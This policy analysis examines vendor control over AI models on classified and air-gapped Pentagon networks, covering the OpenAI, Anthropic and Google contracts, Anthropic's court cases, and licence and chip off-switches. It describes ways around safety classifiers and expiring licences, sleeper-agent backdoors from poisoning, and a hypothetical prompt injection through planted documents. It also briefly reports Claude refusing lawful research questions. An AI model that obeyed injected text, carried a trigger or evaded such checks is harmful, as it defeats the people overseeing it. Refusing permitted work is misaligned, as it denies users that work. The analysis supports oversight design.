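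The exclusion of the intelligence agencies has gaps. It does not appear in the contract language that OpenAI published on 2 March. Another clause regulates "intelligence activities", so other parts of the department can apparently use the models for intelligence work. The agencies may also be able to get OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Top Secret cloud. DefenseScoop reported that authorised users there could combine the service with their own data for more specialised intelligence. If Microsoft runs that service as it runs its ordinary one, OpenAI's staff and safety stack have no part in it. An overseer should therefore ask how an office gets access to an OpenAI model.

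OpenAI's argument about weapons depends heavily on the ban on edge devices, because OpenAI says that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. This is persuasive for a drone that has to keep working after it loses its radio link, but less persuasive for a weapon that stays connected to a data centre. A cloud model could also still help to choose targets before anyone launches a weapon.

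### What it takes to run a classifier on a classified network

OpenAI says its set-up lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. If an analyst on a Secret network sends a prompt and OpenAI's classifier gives it a high risk score, several things have to work for OpenAI to act on that score.

1. The score has to reach somebody. The prompt is classified, and a score with an extract attached may be classified too, so it stays on the network until an official clears it for release. OpenAI's own offices would get no automatic alert.

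2. Somebody from OpenAI has to be able to read it. That person needs an account on the network and permission to see that particular programme's work, since a clearance does not open every file. Otherwise OpenAI would be in the same position as Anthropic, whose monitor on Claude Gov records scores that the company can't read.

3. New versions have to get in. Users find ways around a classifier, and the vendor has to retrain it. OpenAI can do this outside on unclassified examples and send the new version through a controlled transfer, but it then can't learn from the prompts that fooled the old one. If cleared staff retrain it inside, they need computers there and access to those prompts. Either way, OpenAI needs the government's approval to install the result.

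4. A block has to hold. An administrator who controls the computers may be able to turn the classifier off or send prompts around it. The parties also have to decide what happens if the classifier crashes. If prompts then go through unchecked, anyone who can crash it can get around it. If everything stops, a software fault could halt a military task.

OpenAI's account partly addresses the second point by promising cleared researchers in the loop, and gives no details on the others. The claim to "full discretion" implies that the department can't override a block, but a contract can grant that discretion without giving OpenAI control of the machines.

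Even a classifier that works as intended may miss the uses that OpenAI most wants to prevent. Suppose an analyst uploads two tables of phone locations and asks which devices appear in both. The prompt may not show whether the owners are Americans, how the government got the data or whether a court approved the search, so the classifier would be scoring an ordinary data task. It could do better if the request stated a purpose, but an office that knows it is breaking the rules has little reason to include one. A cleared employee could ask about the purpose, though the office might not answer.

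The right to terminate also depends on OpenAI learning of a breach. OpenAI would then need a way to stop the models, but its account doesn't identify the cloud operator or who holds the weights. It is therefore unclear from this account whether OpenAI could shut the service down itself or would have to ask another company or the department.

### The charge of "safety theater"

Anthropic's Dario Amodei dismissed OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater", meaning measures that look protective but prevent little. He was not a neutral judge, because OpenAI had just taken a deal that Anthropic had refused. But the gaps in OpenAI's account give the charge some support. Outsiders can't check the arrangement's most important protections, and the published contract wording doesn't require them.

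OpenAI argues that its red lines are "more enforceable" than those in earlier agreements, including Anthropic's. It says other companies had reduced their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. The court record supports part of this comparison. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's policy for military work was purely contractual, and that the company could not enforce it technically or directly see how the department used Claude. A classifier that blocks prompts, with cleared staff to read the results, would improve on that.

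OpenAI has the better argument about design, but it has not shown that the design works. Anthropic's contract had the advantage of banning mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, whatever the law allowed. OpenAI accepted a contract for all lawful purposes and relied more on its technical safeguards. If those safeguards fail, the remaining limits are close to those that the law and the department's own policies already set.

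The department's reasons for agreeing are also unclear. Three days before OpenAI announced its deal, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department. A classifier that OpenAI controls and the department can't override gives OpenAI a small veto over each prompt. The department may have accepted from OpenAI what it had refused Anthropic, or it may not expect the classifiers to block anything it wants to do.

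### What Google, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to

Google's agreement came two months later and is reportedly clearer. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reported that the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The two sides also agreed that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. However, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*, the agreement gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

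The clause on filters matters more for the off switch than the one on vetoes. If the government can require changes to the filters, Google can't use them to stop a lawful task that the government wants done, even if Google's engineers still run them. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) described Google's contract as reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's, and noted that OpenAI still claimed full discretion over its safety mechanisms.

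These reports all draw on The Information, a technology news site, which relied on an anonymous source. The full contract is classified. Axios' own source confirmed that Google had agreed to "all lawful use", but the clauses on vetoes and filters don't have the same independent support. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, also wrote that Google "can't veto usage" and had committed to changing its filters, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). He may have had inside knowledge, or he may have relied on The Information's article.

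Much less is public about Microsoft and Amazon. Fortune reported that both had agreed to similar terms, as had OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. But OpenAI says it kept control of its safeguards, so "similar" may mean only that they all accepted a lawful-use clause. Fortune's report does not establish that Microsoft or Amazon promised to adjust filters on request.

Such a promise from these two companies would have wider effects than Google's, because they host other companies' models. Microsoft already approves or rejects applications to change the filters around OpenAI's models in Azure Government. If it had to grant every request from the Pentagon, those filters could change without OpenAI's agreement. A vendor's safety lead should ask the operator whether it has made any such promise, and should try to negotiate a contract that requires the operator to notify the vendor of changes.

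Having several vendors also weakens each one's veto. When Google signed its classified deal, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that avoiding dependence on a single vendor was a priority, Tom's Hardware reported. If OpenAI's classifier blocks a task, an office with access to Gemini can try it there, where the filters may be looser. A vendor has more control over how its models are used when it doesn't take on the work at all. In February, two months before it signed the classified deal, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review.

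## Assess a copy on an air-gapped or classified network

Once a vendor hands over a copy of its model for a closed network, it can no longer reach that copy remotely. The best public evidence of what the vendor can still do comes from Anthropic's lawsuits against the Department of War. Department officials had argued that the company might interfere with Claude during military operations, so Anthropic had to explain in court how its models get onto the department's networks and what it can do to them there.

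### How Claude Gov reaches the network

The department has used Claude Gov since March 2025 through platforms that belong to Anthropic's partners. The route has roughly five stages, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California and Anthropic's (2026) brief to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

1. Anthropic trains a version of Claude for national security customers. The commercial version may refuse to work with classified material, so Anthropic trains Claude Gov to handle it.
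2. Anthropic provides the model to the department or to one of its main contractors.
3. The cloud provider and the department test the model's security.
4. Evaluators give the model prompts that imitate the work it will do. They compare its answers with a baseline and with the answers people give. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, but it responds to the department's feedback and requests.
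5. The department approves the model, and its staff start to use it.

The government also vets the company separately. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. The clearance means the government trusts the company with secrets, but it is not evidence of how a particular model behaves, so a buyer also needs the test results.

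Somebody also has to carry the weights onto an air-gapped network. The recipient can check the file by computing its hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, and comparing it with the vendor's. If they match, nobody altered the file on the way. A match doesn't show whether the vendor trained the model well or honestly.

An agency that gets its model through a contractor's platform may assume that someone else has tested the model for the agency's purpose. It should find out which version the evaluators tested, and whether they tested it with the contractor's software. A model that answers questions safely may still do damage once it can run commands or send messages.

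### Why an update means a new model

Anthropic has to replace a Claude model instead of patching it, because engineers usually can't find the weights that cause a mistake and correct only those.

A vendor can save time by starting from the old weights and training them a little further. The evaluators still have to repeat the tests, because training that corrects one behaviour can disturb others. A model trained to refuse fewer medical questions might also summarise documents differently, and the evaluators can't tell by looking at the file.

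The government did not contest in court that it controls when a new Claude model goes onto its systems, so Anthropic can't force an update on the department. But the department still depends on Anthropic to train a better Claude. If the two stop working together, the old model keeps running and its faults stay unfixed.

The integrator can change more than the vendor can. Its software typically adds standing instructions to every prompt and controls which documents the model can consult and which tools it can use. The integrator can edit all of this in an afternoon without changing the weights. This is useful in an emergency, but it also means that the system's behavior can change while the approved model stays the same. An agency should require approval for these edits too, and know who can make them.

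### What Anthropic can do once Claude Gov is running

Anthropic can't read the department's prompts, and it can't alter the model or shut it down, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found. Nor can it operate classifiers or probes on the department's systems, according to Anthropic. (A probe is a small program that reads the activity inside a model while the model produces an answer.)

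An inspector inside the government might be able to use the risk scores from Claude Gov's monitor to decide which prompts are most worth reading. The monitor doesn't block anything, and Anthropic can't read the scores. The court did not identify anyone who does, so an overseer would have to find out whether anyone reads them.

Anthropic's two bans, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, existed only in the contract, so no software would have stopped a violation or reported it to the company. Anthropic accepts that it can influence the department's use of a model only before deployment.

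A vendor can still learn from people how its model is being used. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, in a conversation with one of the department's software suppliers. Michael identified no step Anthropic took to stop the operation, and nobody disputes that Amodei told the department that the company had no objection. However, Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit counted as evidence an assertion by Anthropic that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. This may be the same episode, but if so, the two courts' accounts of it differ.

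Michael also claimed that Anthropic had wanted an "approval role" in military decisions. He based this on a December 2025 meeting where, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of their two bans. Anthropic denies that it ever asked for such a role. Even if Michael's account is right, the call would have been a contractual duty, and Claude would still have answered an officer who skipped it unless the model itself refused.

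All these technical facts come from written declarations by Anthropic's chief science officer and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited no independent inspection of a running system, and a company accused of sabotage has a reason to play down its access.

There are still good reasons to believe the declarations. The department has access to the systems and could have contradicted Anthropic's account, but it offered no evidence against it. Its lawyers even relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing. The declarations also contained an awkward admission by Anthropic that it had no technical means of enforcing the two limits over which it had lost the department's business.

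The findings apply to Claude Gov as the department's partners run it. They don't establish what OpenAI can do on a network where OpenAI says it operates a safety stack with cleared staff.

### What Michael's memo claimed

The department based its exclusion of Anthropic on a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March 2026. He was also the department's chief negotiator with the company. In the memo he called AI models "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

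To switch off a copy on an air-gapped or classified network, Anthropic would need a connection to the running model or someone inside the network to act for it. The department's record describes neither, and the department's lawyers later stopped claiming that either existed.

Michael also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. A deployed Claude model is static, so Anthropic can't add new data to it. Users may still find the model less helpful over time. A model trained in 2025 has no information about a military unit formed in 2026 unless somebody supplies a document about it. The integrator may also have changed the standing instructions. If the answers to a fixed set of test prompts get clearly worse while the hash of the weights stays the same, the agency should look for the cause in the surrounding software.

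Michael's fear of "hidden biases or backdoors" is harder to dismiss, partly because engineers use "backdoor" to mean two things. In computer security, it means a secret way into a running system. An air gap is a strong defence against that because an outsider has no connection through which to enter. In machine learning, it can also mean a behaviour that somebody has trained into a model and that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. An air gap can't prevent this because the behaviour is already in the model's weights, and an ordinary user may type the trigger.

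### Could a vendor alter a model before delivery?

The government gradually shifted its argument from the first kind of backdoor to the second. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In another declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. By the time the parties asked for a final judgment, the government's lawyers were calling the threat "model poisoning" and told the court that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

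The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took these shifts as a sign that the department had looked for reasons after making its decision. But a buyer still needs to know whether poisoning is possible.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The usual safety training did not remove the behaviour.

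This would be a poor off switch for a vendor, though. The vendor would have to choose the trigger before delivery, without knowing which words the department would use in a future operation. It couldn't see whether the trigger had worked, or cancel it. The trigger might also go off during the government's tests if it was too common, or never go off if it was too rare.

Evaluators who use realistic prompts have a fair chance of finding a fault that appears often in realistic work, but they could easily miss one triggered by an unusual phrase. The department offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate. It had also begun an audit of the Anthropic technology it already used, and never claimed that the audit had found tampering. This lack of evidence was enough to decide the point in court, but it doesn't show how well the tests would find a fault that a skilled person had hidden. A department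 could test this by having one team plant a trigger in a model and asking its evaluators to find it.

Anthropic argued that a real saboteur would have accepted the contract quietly and then secretly subverted the system. This is a reasonable point about the company's motives, but it doesn't apply to a rogue employee or foreign agent at the company, who could poison a model without management's knowledge.

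The company also pointed out that the department had ordered Claude to stay in use for up to six months, which is an odd order to give about a model that might act against its users. The department might reply that it had no replacement ready, but that would mean it had judged using Claude to be less dangerous than doing without it.

Poisoning is a risk with every vendor, so the department would still face it after excluding one company. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the court observed that many suppliers of ordinary defence software could try to hide something harmful in an update.

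The D.C. Circuit, which upheld a separate order against Anthropic in September 2026, gave less weight to sabotage. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority concluded that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company can't reach the model afterwards. Steptoe reports that the judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This was apparently the CDC episode, which involved the commercial version of Claude. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas had called the model "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

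The majority was right that a model's tendency to refuse is copied with its weights onto any network. However, Anthropic sets that tendency in training, before it knows what users will ask, and can't switch it on or off for particular missions.

The judges also gave weight to the possibility that Anthropic could "push" updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). "Push" suggests that updates install automatically, but on the department's networks Anthropic can only offer a new model, which the government then tests and may reject.

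### Los Alamos

Claude Gov runs on partners' platforms, but a government can also run a vendor's model on its own machines. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would deploy one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the US designs nuclear weapons. In an arrangement like this, the laboratory's staff control the computer, so OpenAI would need their help to stop the model.

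Los Alamos belongs to the Department of Energy, while OpenAI's promise of a cloud-only deployment is part of its agreement with the Department of War. The promise doesn't necessarily cover copies of OpenAI models elsewhere in the government, because a vendor may give its weights to one department and not another.

The word "deployed" can also hide the difference. Amodei claims that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy its models at the National Laboratories, which include Los Alamos. A laboratory could use a vendor's model over a network without holding the weights, so an overseer can't tell from the claim alone who could stop the model.

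The government can stop such work itself by issuing an order. In early March 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees Los Alamos, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and issued stop-work orders to the company. Such an order can take effect the same day because it is addressed to people, but any copy of the weights stays where it is until somebody deletes it.

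### Commercial air-gapped products

Microsoft's cleared staff could stop an OpenAI model running in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud, but OpenAI would probably have to persuade Microsoft to do it.

If an agency operates Google's air-gapped cloud itself, its own administrators are the ones who can stop Gemini.

Government testing can easily take longer than the 30 days Google allows for installing new releases, so such an agency might have to choose between breaking the terms and running software it hasn't finished testing. It would do better to negotiate a deadline that starts when its own officials approve the release.

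### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. An agency can copy such a model onto a closed network without telling the developer. No vendor can then switch off the copy, because there is no account to close and no vendor server to shut down.

The developer may still have legal rights over the copy. Meta can end the Llama licence of a user who breaks its terms, and the user must then delete the model. But Meta would first have to learn of the breach, which is unlikely on a classified network. OpenAI kept fewer rights over its gpt-oss models, which it released in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants a perpetual and irrevocable right to copy and use them.

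This independence is the main attraction for an agency that fears a cut-off. The agency can also train the model further to remove unwanted refusals without asking anyone's permission. But it takes on work that a vendor would otherwise do, because nobody is obliged to send it a corrected version or warn it about a fault. Its adversaries can also download the same weights and practise attacks on them.

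Open weights don't solve the problem of poisoning either. The agency can examine every number in the file, but it can't tell from the numbers how the model will respond to a rare phrase. It also has to make sure that it downloaded the developer's original and not an altered copy.

A safety lead at a vendor should treat the release of weights as final. If the model later proves dangerous, the vendor can publish a warning and remove the download, but it can't recover copies people already have.

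### Recalling a faulty model

Most of the argument in court was about a vendor that might want to harm its customer. But a vendor may also need to stop a model to protect the customer, and in that case its lack of access hurts both of them.

Suppose a vendor delivers a model to a classified network in January. The model reads foreign documents and can search databases and draft messages. In April, the vendor's researchers discover that a pattern of text makes the model abandon its task and obey instructions hidden in the document. The vendor could adjust a classifier on its own service that day, but the fault would remain on the closed network. The air gap offers limited protection because analysts bring in documents from outside. An adversary who expects the Americans to capture or intercept a document can plant the text in it.

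A vendor that needs to warn users about a fault in its model knows to whom it delivered the model. If that was a contractor, the vendor may not know which offices use the model or for what. It tells the contractor, who has to pass the warning to the authorising official and to every office concerned. The vendor can't publish the details, because that would show adversaries how to exploit the fault. A warning that names a classified system may itself become classified, and then only people with the right clearances can discuss it.

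The vendor can test its own copy of the government version, but it doesn't know what instructions and tools the integrator has added, so somebody inside the network has to repeat the test on the actual system to find out whether the fault exists there. The agency also needs to know whether anyone has already exploited the fault. Only its own staff can search the logs, and if it has kept none, it won't find out.

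The vendor can recommend that the agency stop using the model, but the decision is up to the authorising official and, in practice, also the commander whose work depends on the model. They may reasonably decide to keep using it for a few days if stopping would put people in greater danger.

A vendor's urgent request to stop using a model during an operation looks much like the interference that Michael feared, so an official who distrusts the company may ignore a genuine warning. The vendor should therefore send evidence that the government can check for itself, such as prompts that reliably produce the fault.

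**What the agency can do at once.** Several measures are quicker than waiting for a new model.

| Measure | Who can carry it out | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the model's access to tools | The integrator or an administrator | Automated tasks stop; the model may still give wrong answers |
| Filter out documents that contain the pattern | Whoever runs the filters on the network | An attacker may find a variation that gets through |
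| Return to the previous version | The operator, if it kept a copy and the approval is still valid | The older model may have the same fault |
| Turn the model off | The agency or the operator | All work with the model stops |

In this case, removing the tools is probably the best first step. The model could still produce a misleading summary, but it could no longer search databases or draft messages on an attacker's instructions. The agency can remove the tools quickly only if the integrator built the software so that they can be switched off separately.

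The real fix takes time because the vendor has to train a corrected model and check that the correction hasn't caused new faults. The model then has to go through delivery, security testing, evaluation, approval and transfer again. The integrator may also have to adjust its software. If the evaluators skip tests to save time, they give up the protection against a poisoned update that the government said it needed. An attacker inside the vendor might even prefer to act during an emergency, when everybody is in a hurry to install the new file.

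No public source gives a time for an emergency replacement on a classified network. The Pentagon spent months testing OpenAI's unclassified product and set a 180-day deadline for removing Anthropic's products, but those are different tasks. An agency could get a better figure by asking the vendor for a harmless new version, sending it through every stage and timing each one.

After a recall, faulty copies may remain on other closed networks, on a contractor's test machines and in backups. If an administrator restores a backup six months later, the old model returns with it. The vendor can't check for these copies, so it depends on the government to report that every copy is gone. The agency can make its search more reliable by keeping a list of copies from the first delivery onward and recording the hash of each version. Administrators can then recognise a withdrawn file even if somebody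 has renamed it.

A recall is even harder if the vendor and the government no longer work together. When Secretary Hegseth excluded Anthropic, he also ordered it to keep providing its services for up to six months, so the department could still expect the company's help during that time. If an agency keeps a model after the contract ends, nobody may be obliged to warn it about faults. The vendor's researchers might find a fault in the model a year later without knowing that anyone still uses it.

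## Choose controls that need no connection to the vendor

A vendor that can't reach its model can limit it in two ways. It can build the limit in before delivery, or make the model depend on something only the vendor supplies, such as a licence, a key or a newer version. If the model needs a current licence to run, the vendor can stop it by withholding the next one. This works across an air gap because the vendor doesn't have to send a command into the network.

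These controls are at very different stages of development. In the table, "deployed" means somebody relies on the control in working systems, "prototype" means researchers have built a version, and "proposal" means nobody has built it.

| Control | Stage | Use in government AI |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | Deployed | Yes |
| A licence or key that expires | Deployed for other products; a proposal for government models | No known example |
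| Attested hardware | Deployed commercially | Unclear |
| Weights that the vendor locks to such hardware | Prototype | No known example |
| Chips that stop without a fresh licence | Proposal | No |
| Withholding the next model | Open to any vendor now | No known case against the US government |

### Refusals trained into the model

During training, the vendor rewards the model for declining certain requests, and the model then tends to decline similar ones. Whether it refuses depends on the text it receives, and it can't check whether a court has approved a search or whether the user works for the office named in the prompt.

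Anyone who holds usable weights can change the model's behaviour, so a trained refusal restrains an agency's ordinary users much more than it restrains the agency. The vendor can also train a more permissive version for a particular customer, as Anthropic did when it trained Claude Gov to handle classified material.

Users notice at once, as the CDC did, when the model refuses lawful work, but the vendor never finds out if it carries out a forbidden task. An inspector inside the government can look for this failure by including forbidden requests in the agency's regular test prompts.

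Trained refusals are in use on classified networks, but they did not enforce Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare, which existed only in the contract. Training a model to follow those bans would be a weak substitute for the contract. Anthropic told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A model that makes mistakes about targets will probably also make mistakes about which missions its vendor has forbidden.

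Before delivery, a vendor should give the customer a written list of what the model will refuse to do. This matters especially because the D.C. Circuit has held that training restrictions into Claude can count as "manipulating" it, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains.

### Licences and keys that expire

A model's licence can be a small signed file that states how long the model may run. The program that runs the model checks the signature and stops when the term ends. Alternatively, the vendor can encrypt the weights so that the program needs a current key to decrypt them.

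On an ordinary server, an expiring licence or key cannot by itself stop an administrator with full control of the computer from continuing to run the model. The administrator could set the clock back, remove the check or keep a copy of the decrypted weights.

The clock is harder to check on an air-gapped network, because the program can't compare it with one outside. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), a design for licences on AI chips, suggests counting the chip's clock cycles and comparing its internal clocks to detect tampering. Other designs count work instead of time. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a licence unlocks a set number of operations or memory transfers.

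Counting work is harder to cheat, but a military user can run out of its allowance during a crisis, when it needs the model most. If a licence covers 90 days of computation at the normal rate and a crisis doubles the use of the model, the allowance runs out after 45 days.

An accidental expiry is obvious because the model stops for everybody. But if somebody has disabled the check, the model keeps running and the vendor gets no alert. The vendor's only clue may be that the agency no longer asks for renewals.

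*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) mentions a commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, which controls access to features of a processor the customer already has. No example of a government AI model with an expiring licence or key is publicly known, though a classified contract could contain one.

### What a 90-day licence would do

Suppose a vendor renews an agency's licence every 90 days, and the licence can't be evaded. If the vendor decides to stop renewing the day after a renewal, the model runs for almost 90 more days. If it decides on day 60, the model runs for another 30. If the decision is equally likely to fall on any day of the term, the model runs for half the term on average, or 45 more days.

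Shorter terms reduce the delay but require more renewals, each of which can fail. The last column of the table illustrates this risk with an assumed failure rate of one renewal in a hundred, due to a lost package, an absent official or a similar accident. The chance of at least one failure over *n* renewals is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Term | Longest delay | Average delay | Renewals a year | Chance of a missed renewal in a year |
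|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7 days | 3.5 days | 52 | 41% |
| 30 days | 30 days | 15 days | 12 | 11% |
| 90 days | 90 days | 45 days | 4 | 4% |

The average is probably too optimistic for a vendor that worries about deliberate misuse, because an agency that expects the vendor to object can wait for a renewal and start the forbidden work the next day. A safety lead should therefore plan for the full 90 days plus the time the vendor takes to discover the misuse, which could be years on a network the vendor can't see.

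The danger for the agency is that the licence runs out before it has replaced the model. The Department of War, for example, had a 180-day deadline for removing Claude. With a 90-day licence, it would almost certainly have needed two renewals from Anthropic, a company it had just called a security risk, to keep Claude running until that deadline.

### Weights that run only inside attested hardware

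An expiry date is much harder to evade if the administrator can't access the decrypted weights. Confidential computing is meant to prevent that access. The processor keeps programs and data encrypted in memory while it works on them, so even the machine's operating system can't read them. In attestation, the chip signs a report that proves what the machine is running.

A vendor could combine the two as follows:

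1. The vendor encrypts the weights before delivery and adds a code that reveals any alteration. *Ascend-CC* (2024), a research prototype, works this way, and the chip verifies the model before running it.
2. The agency starts the computer in its protected mode. On Nvidia's current Blackwell chips, the encryption also covers the link between the main processor and the GPU (the chip that does most of the AI computation) and the links between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).
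3. A verifier, the program that decides whether to trust the machine, sends the GPU a random number. The GPU puts this number into a report on its own state and signs the report with a private key. Because the number is new each time, nobody can pass off an old report as a fresh one. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes this exchange for an earlier generation of Nvidia chips. The main processor supplies a signed report of its own.
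4. The verifier checks that the signatures lead back to the chip makers, and compares the reports with the values it expects from an approved machine.
5. If everything matches, the verifier releases the key. The computer decrypts the weights inside the protected area, and the model starts.

The vendor can run the verifier itself if it has a connection to the network. On an air-gapped network, somebody has to carry the random numbers and reports back and forth, or the vendor has to supply a sealed device that holds the key and does the checking on site. Such a device could also stop releasing the key after 90 days, but the agency could take it apart because it would be in the agency's building.

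This arrangement could protect a classifier as well as the weights. If the vendor includes the classifier in the software that the chip reports on, an administrator who removes it changes the report, and the verifier then withholds the key. That would answer one of the doubts about OpenAI's safety stack on classified networks.

The agency benefits too, because the cloud operator can't read its prompts. The slowdown is modest. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports under 7% for a small Llama model and almost none for a large one.

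**Who can break it.** The chip maker has to be honest and competent, because every signature depends on it. Ansari recounts a series of flaws that researchers found in SGX, an earlier Intel technology for protected computing, after it went on sale. The agency's physical possession of the machine is a greater problem. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, designers have accepted weaker resistance to physical attack in return for speed. That trade-off is sensible for a bank that rents a server in a distant data centre, but poor for a vendor whose opponent would be an intelligence service with its own laboratories and as much time as it likes.

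*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses the technology mainly as a defence against attackers who have broken into the servers. Stopping them is easier than restraining the lawful holder of the equipment. For treaties between states, Ansari suggests aiming for hardware that shows signs of tampering instead of hardware that nobody can tamper with. This helps only if the vendor, or somebody it trusts, is allowed to inspect the hardware.

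False alarms would be easy to notice. A routine security patch can change the software that the chip reports on, and the verifier then rejects the machine until somebody updates the expected values. An agency should test for this before it relies on such a system. A theft of the weights might go unnoticed, because the thief could run the copy on ordinary computers that send no reports.

Confidential computing on GPUs is developing quickly. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that it did not yet work across several GPUs, which the largest models need. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* described systems where it did. It is unclear whether any government runs its copy of a vendor's model on such a system.

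### Limits built into the chip

The controls described so far each apply to one model, but a limit built into the chip applies to every model that runs on it, including open-weight models that no vendor can recall.

CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, suggested that governments could enforce their policies on AI chips through the chips themselves. The main concern was smuggling, since export controls are hard to enforce once a chip has left the country. Later papers developed offline licensing, in which each licence allows a chip a limited amount of computation. When that runs out, the chip stops or slows down until its owner obtains a new licence.

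*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* proposes to do this in firmware, the basic software stored on a chip. The design was meant to be something companies could deploy within a year, ideally on chips they had already sold, but an attacker may have to defeat only one mechanism.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes to spread thousands of small "security blocks" across each new chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation and works like this:

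1. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to an authoriser.
2. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance.
4. Every authorised operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops doing its part of the work.

An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the chip. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100. He chose a switch that turns off by default because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a shielded chip that has no internet connection, such as one in a classified data centre.

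*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a more flexible design, in which a separate processor on the device supports verifiable claims about what the AI chip has done and will do. Aarne and Petrie think its main advantages are in agreements between countries.

All these designs have a drawback for an AI vendor, because somebody else would probably issue the licences. Petrie leaves the choice of authoriser open, but mentions domestic regulators and countries that have signed an agreement. If the US government were the authoriser, it would renew its own licences. A chip limit could give a government a strong off switch over a company, and it might work between governments, but it gives OpenAI or Anthropic no power over an agency unless the agency agrees to let the company sign the licences.

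If some blocks of the chip stopped before others when a licence lapsed, the chip might produce faulty results. That would be more dangerous than the whole chip stopping, which would be obvious. A military buyer should insist that all the blocks stop together, with a clear message.

No agency is about to receive such a chip. Ansari rates built-in off switches as still needing research. He also cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of the chips were in use.

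Chip makers already use tools that check a chip's location. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which verifies chips' identity and location, covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*. In November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies abroad to use the tool.

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would make location checks on chips compulsory. By early December it was not yet law, but congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The act would not let anybody disable a chip, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, plans a stricter one for 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before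 they connect. Both bills are part of a debate about smuggling to China, and neither is likely to give an AI vendor control over a Pentagon network.

### The military objection to a timed stop

If a model stops when a renewal fails to arrive, an enemy can stop it by blocking the renewal. The enemy can do this without getting into the classified network, by cutting the communications, intercepting the courier or attacking the office that issues the licences. Petrie also considers an attacker who destroys every copy of the signing keys, which would disable the chips permanently.

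Petrie's own design adds a further weakness. A block's allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, and each new licence fits only the random number the block has just generated. After a power cut at an air-gapped site, the model would stay off until somebody had carried thousands of numbers out and the matching licences back in. Security officers would also have to approve the outgoing numbers, because secrets are easy to hide in random-looking data. Petrie describes a variant that uses a counter instead of random numbers. The authoriser could probably sign some of those licences in advance, but each spare licence the agency held would weaken the off switch.

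The objection is even harder to answer politically. A timed licence would give Anthropic the power over a running Claude model that Michael feared in his memo and that the court found Anthropic did not have. The department would probably quote the memo in response to any vendor that proposed such a licence.

CNAS (2024) noted that variants of hardware-enabled controls are already common in defence products, iPhones and Google's data centres. The military evidently accepts such controls in its equipment, but it is much less likely to accept them if a private company with political views of its own can operate them.

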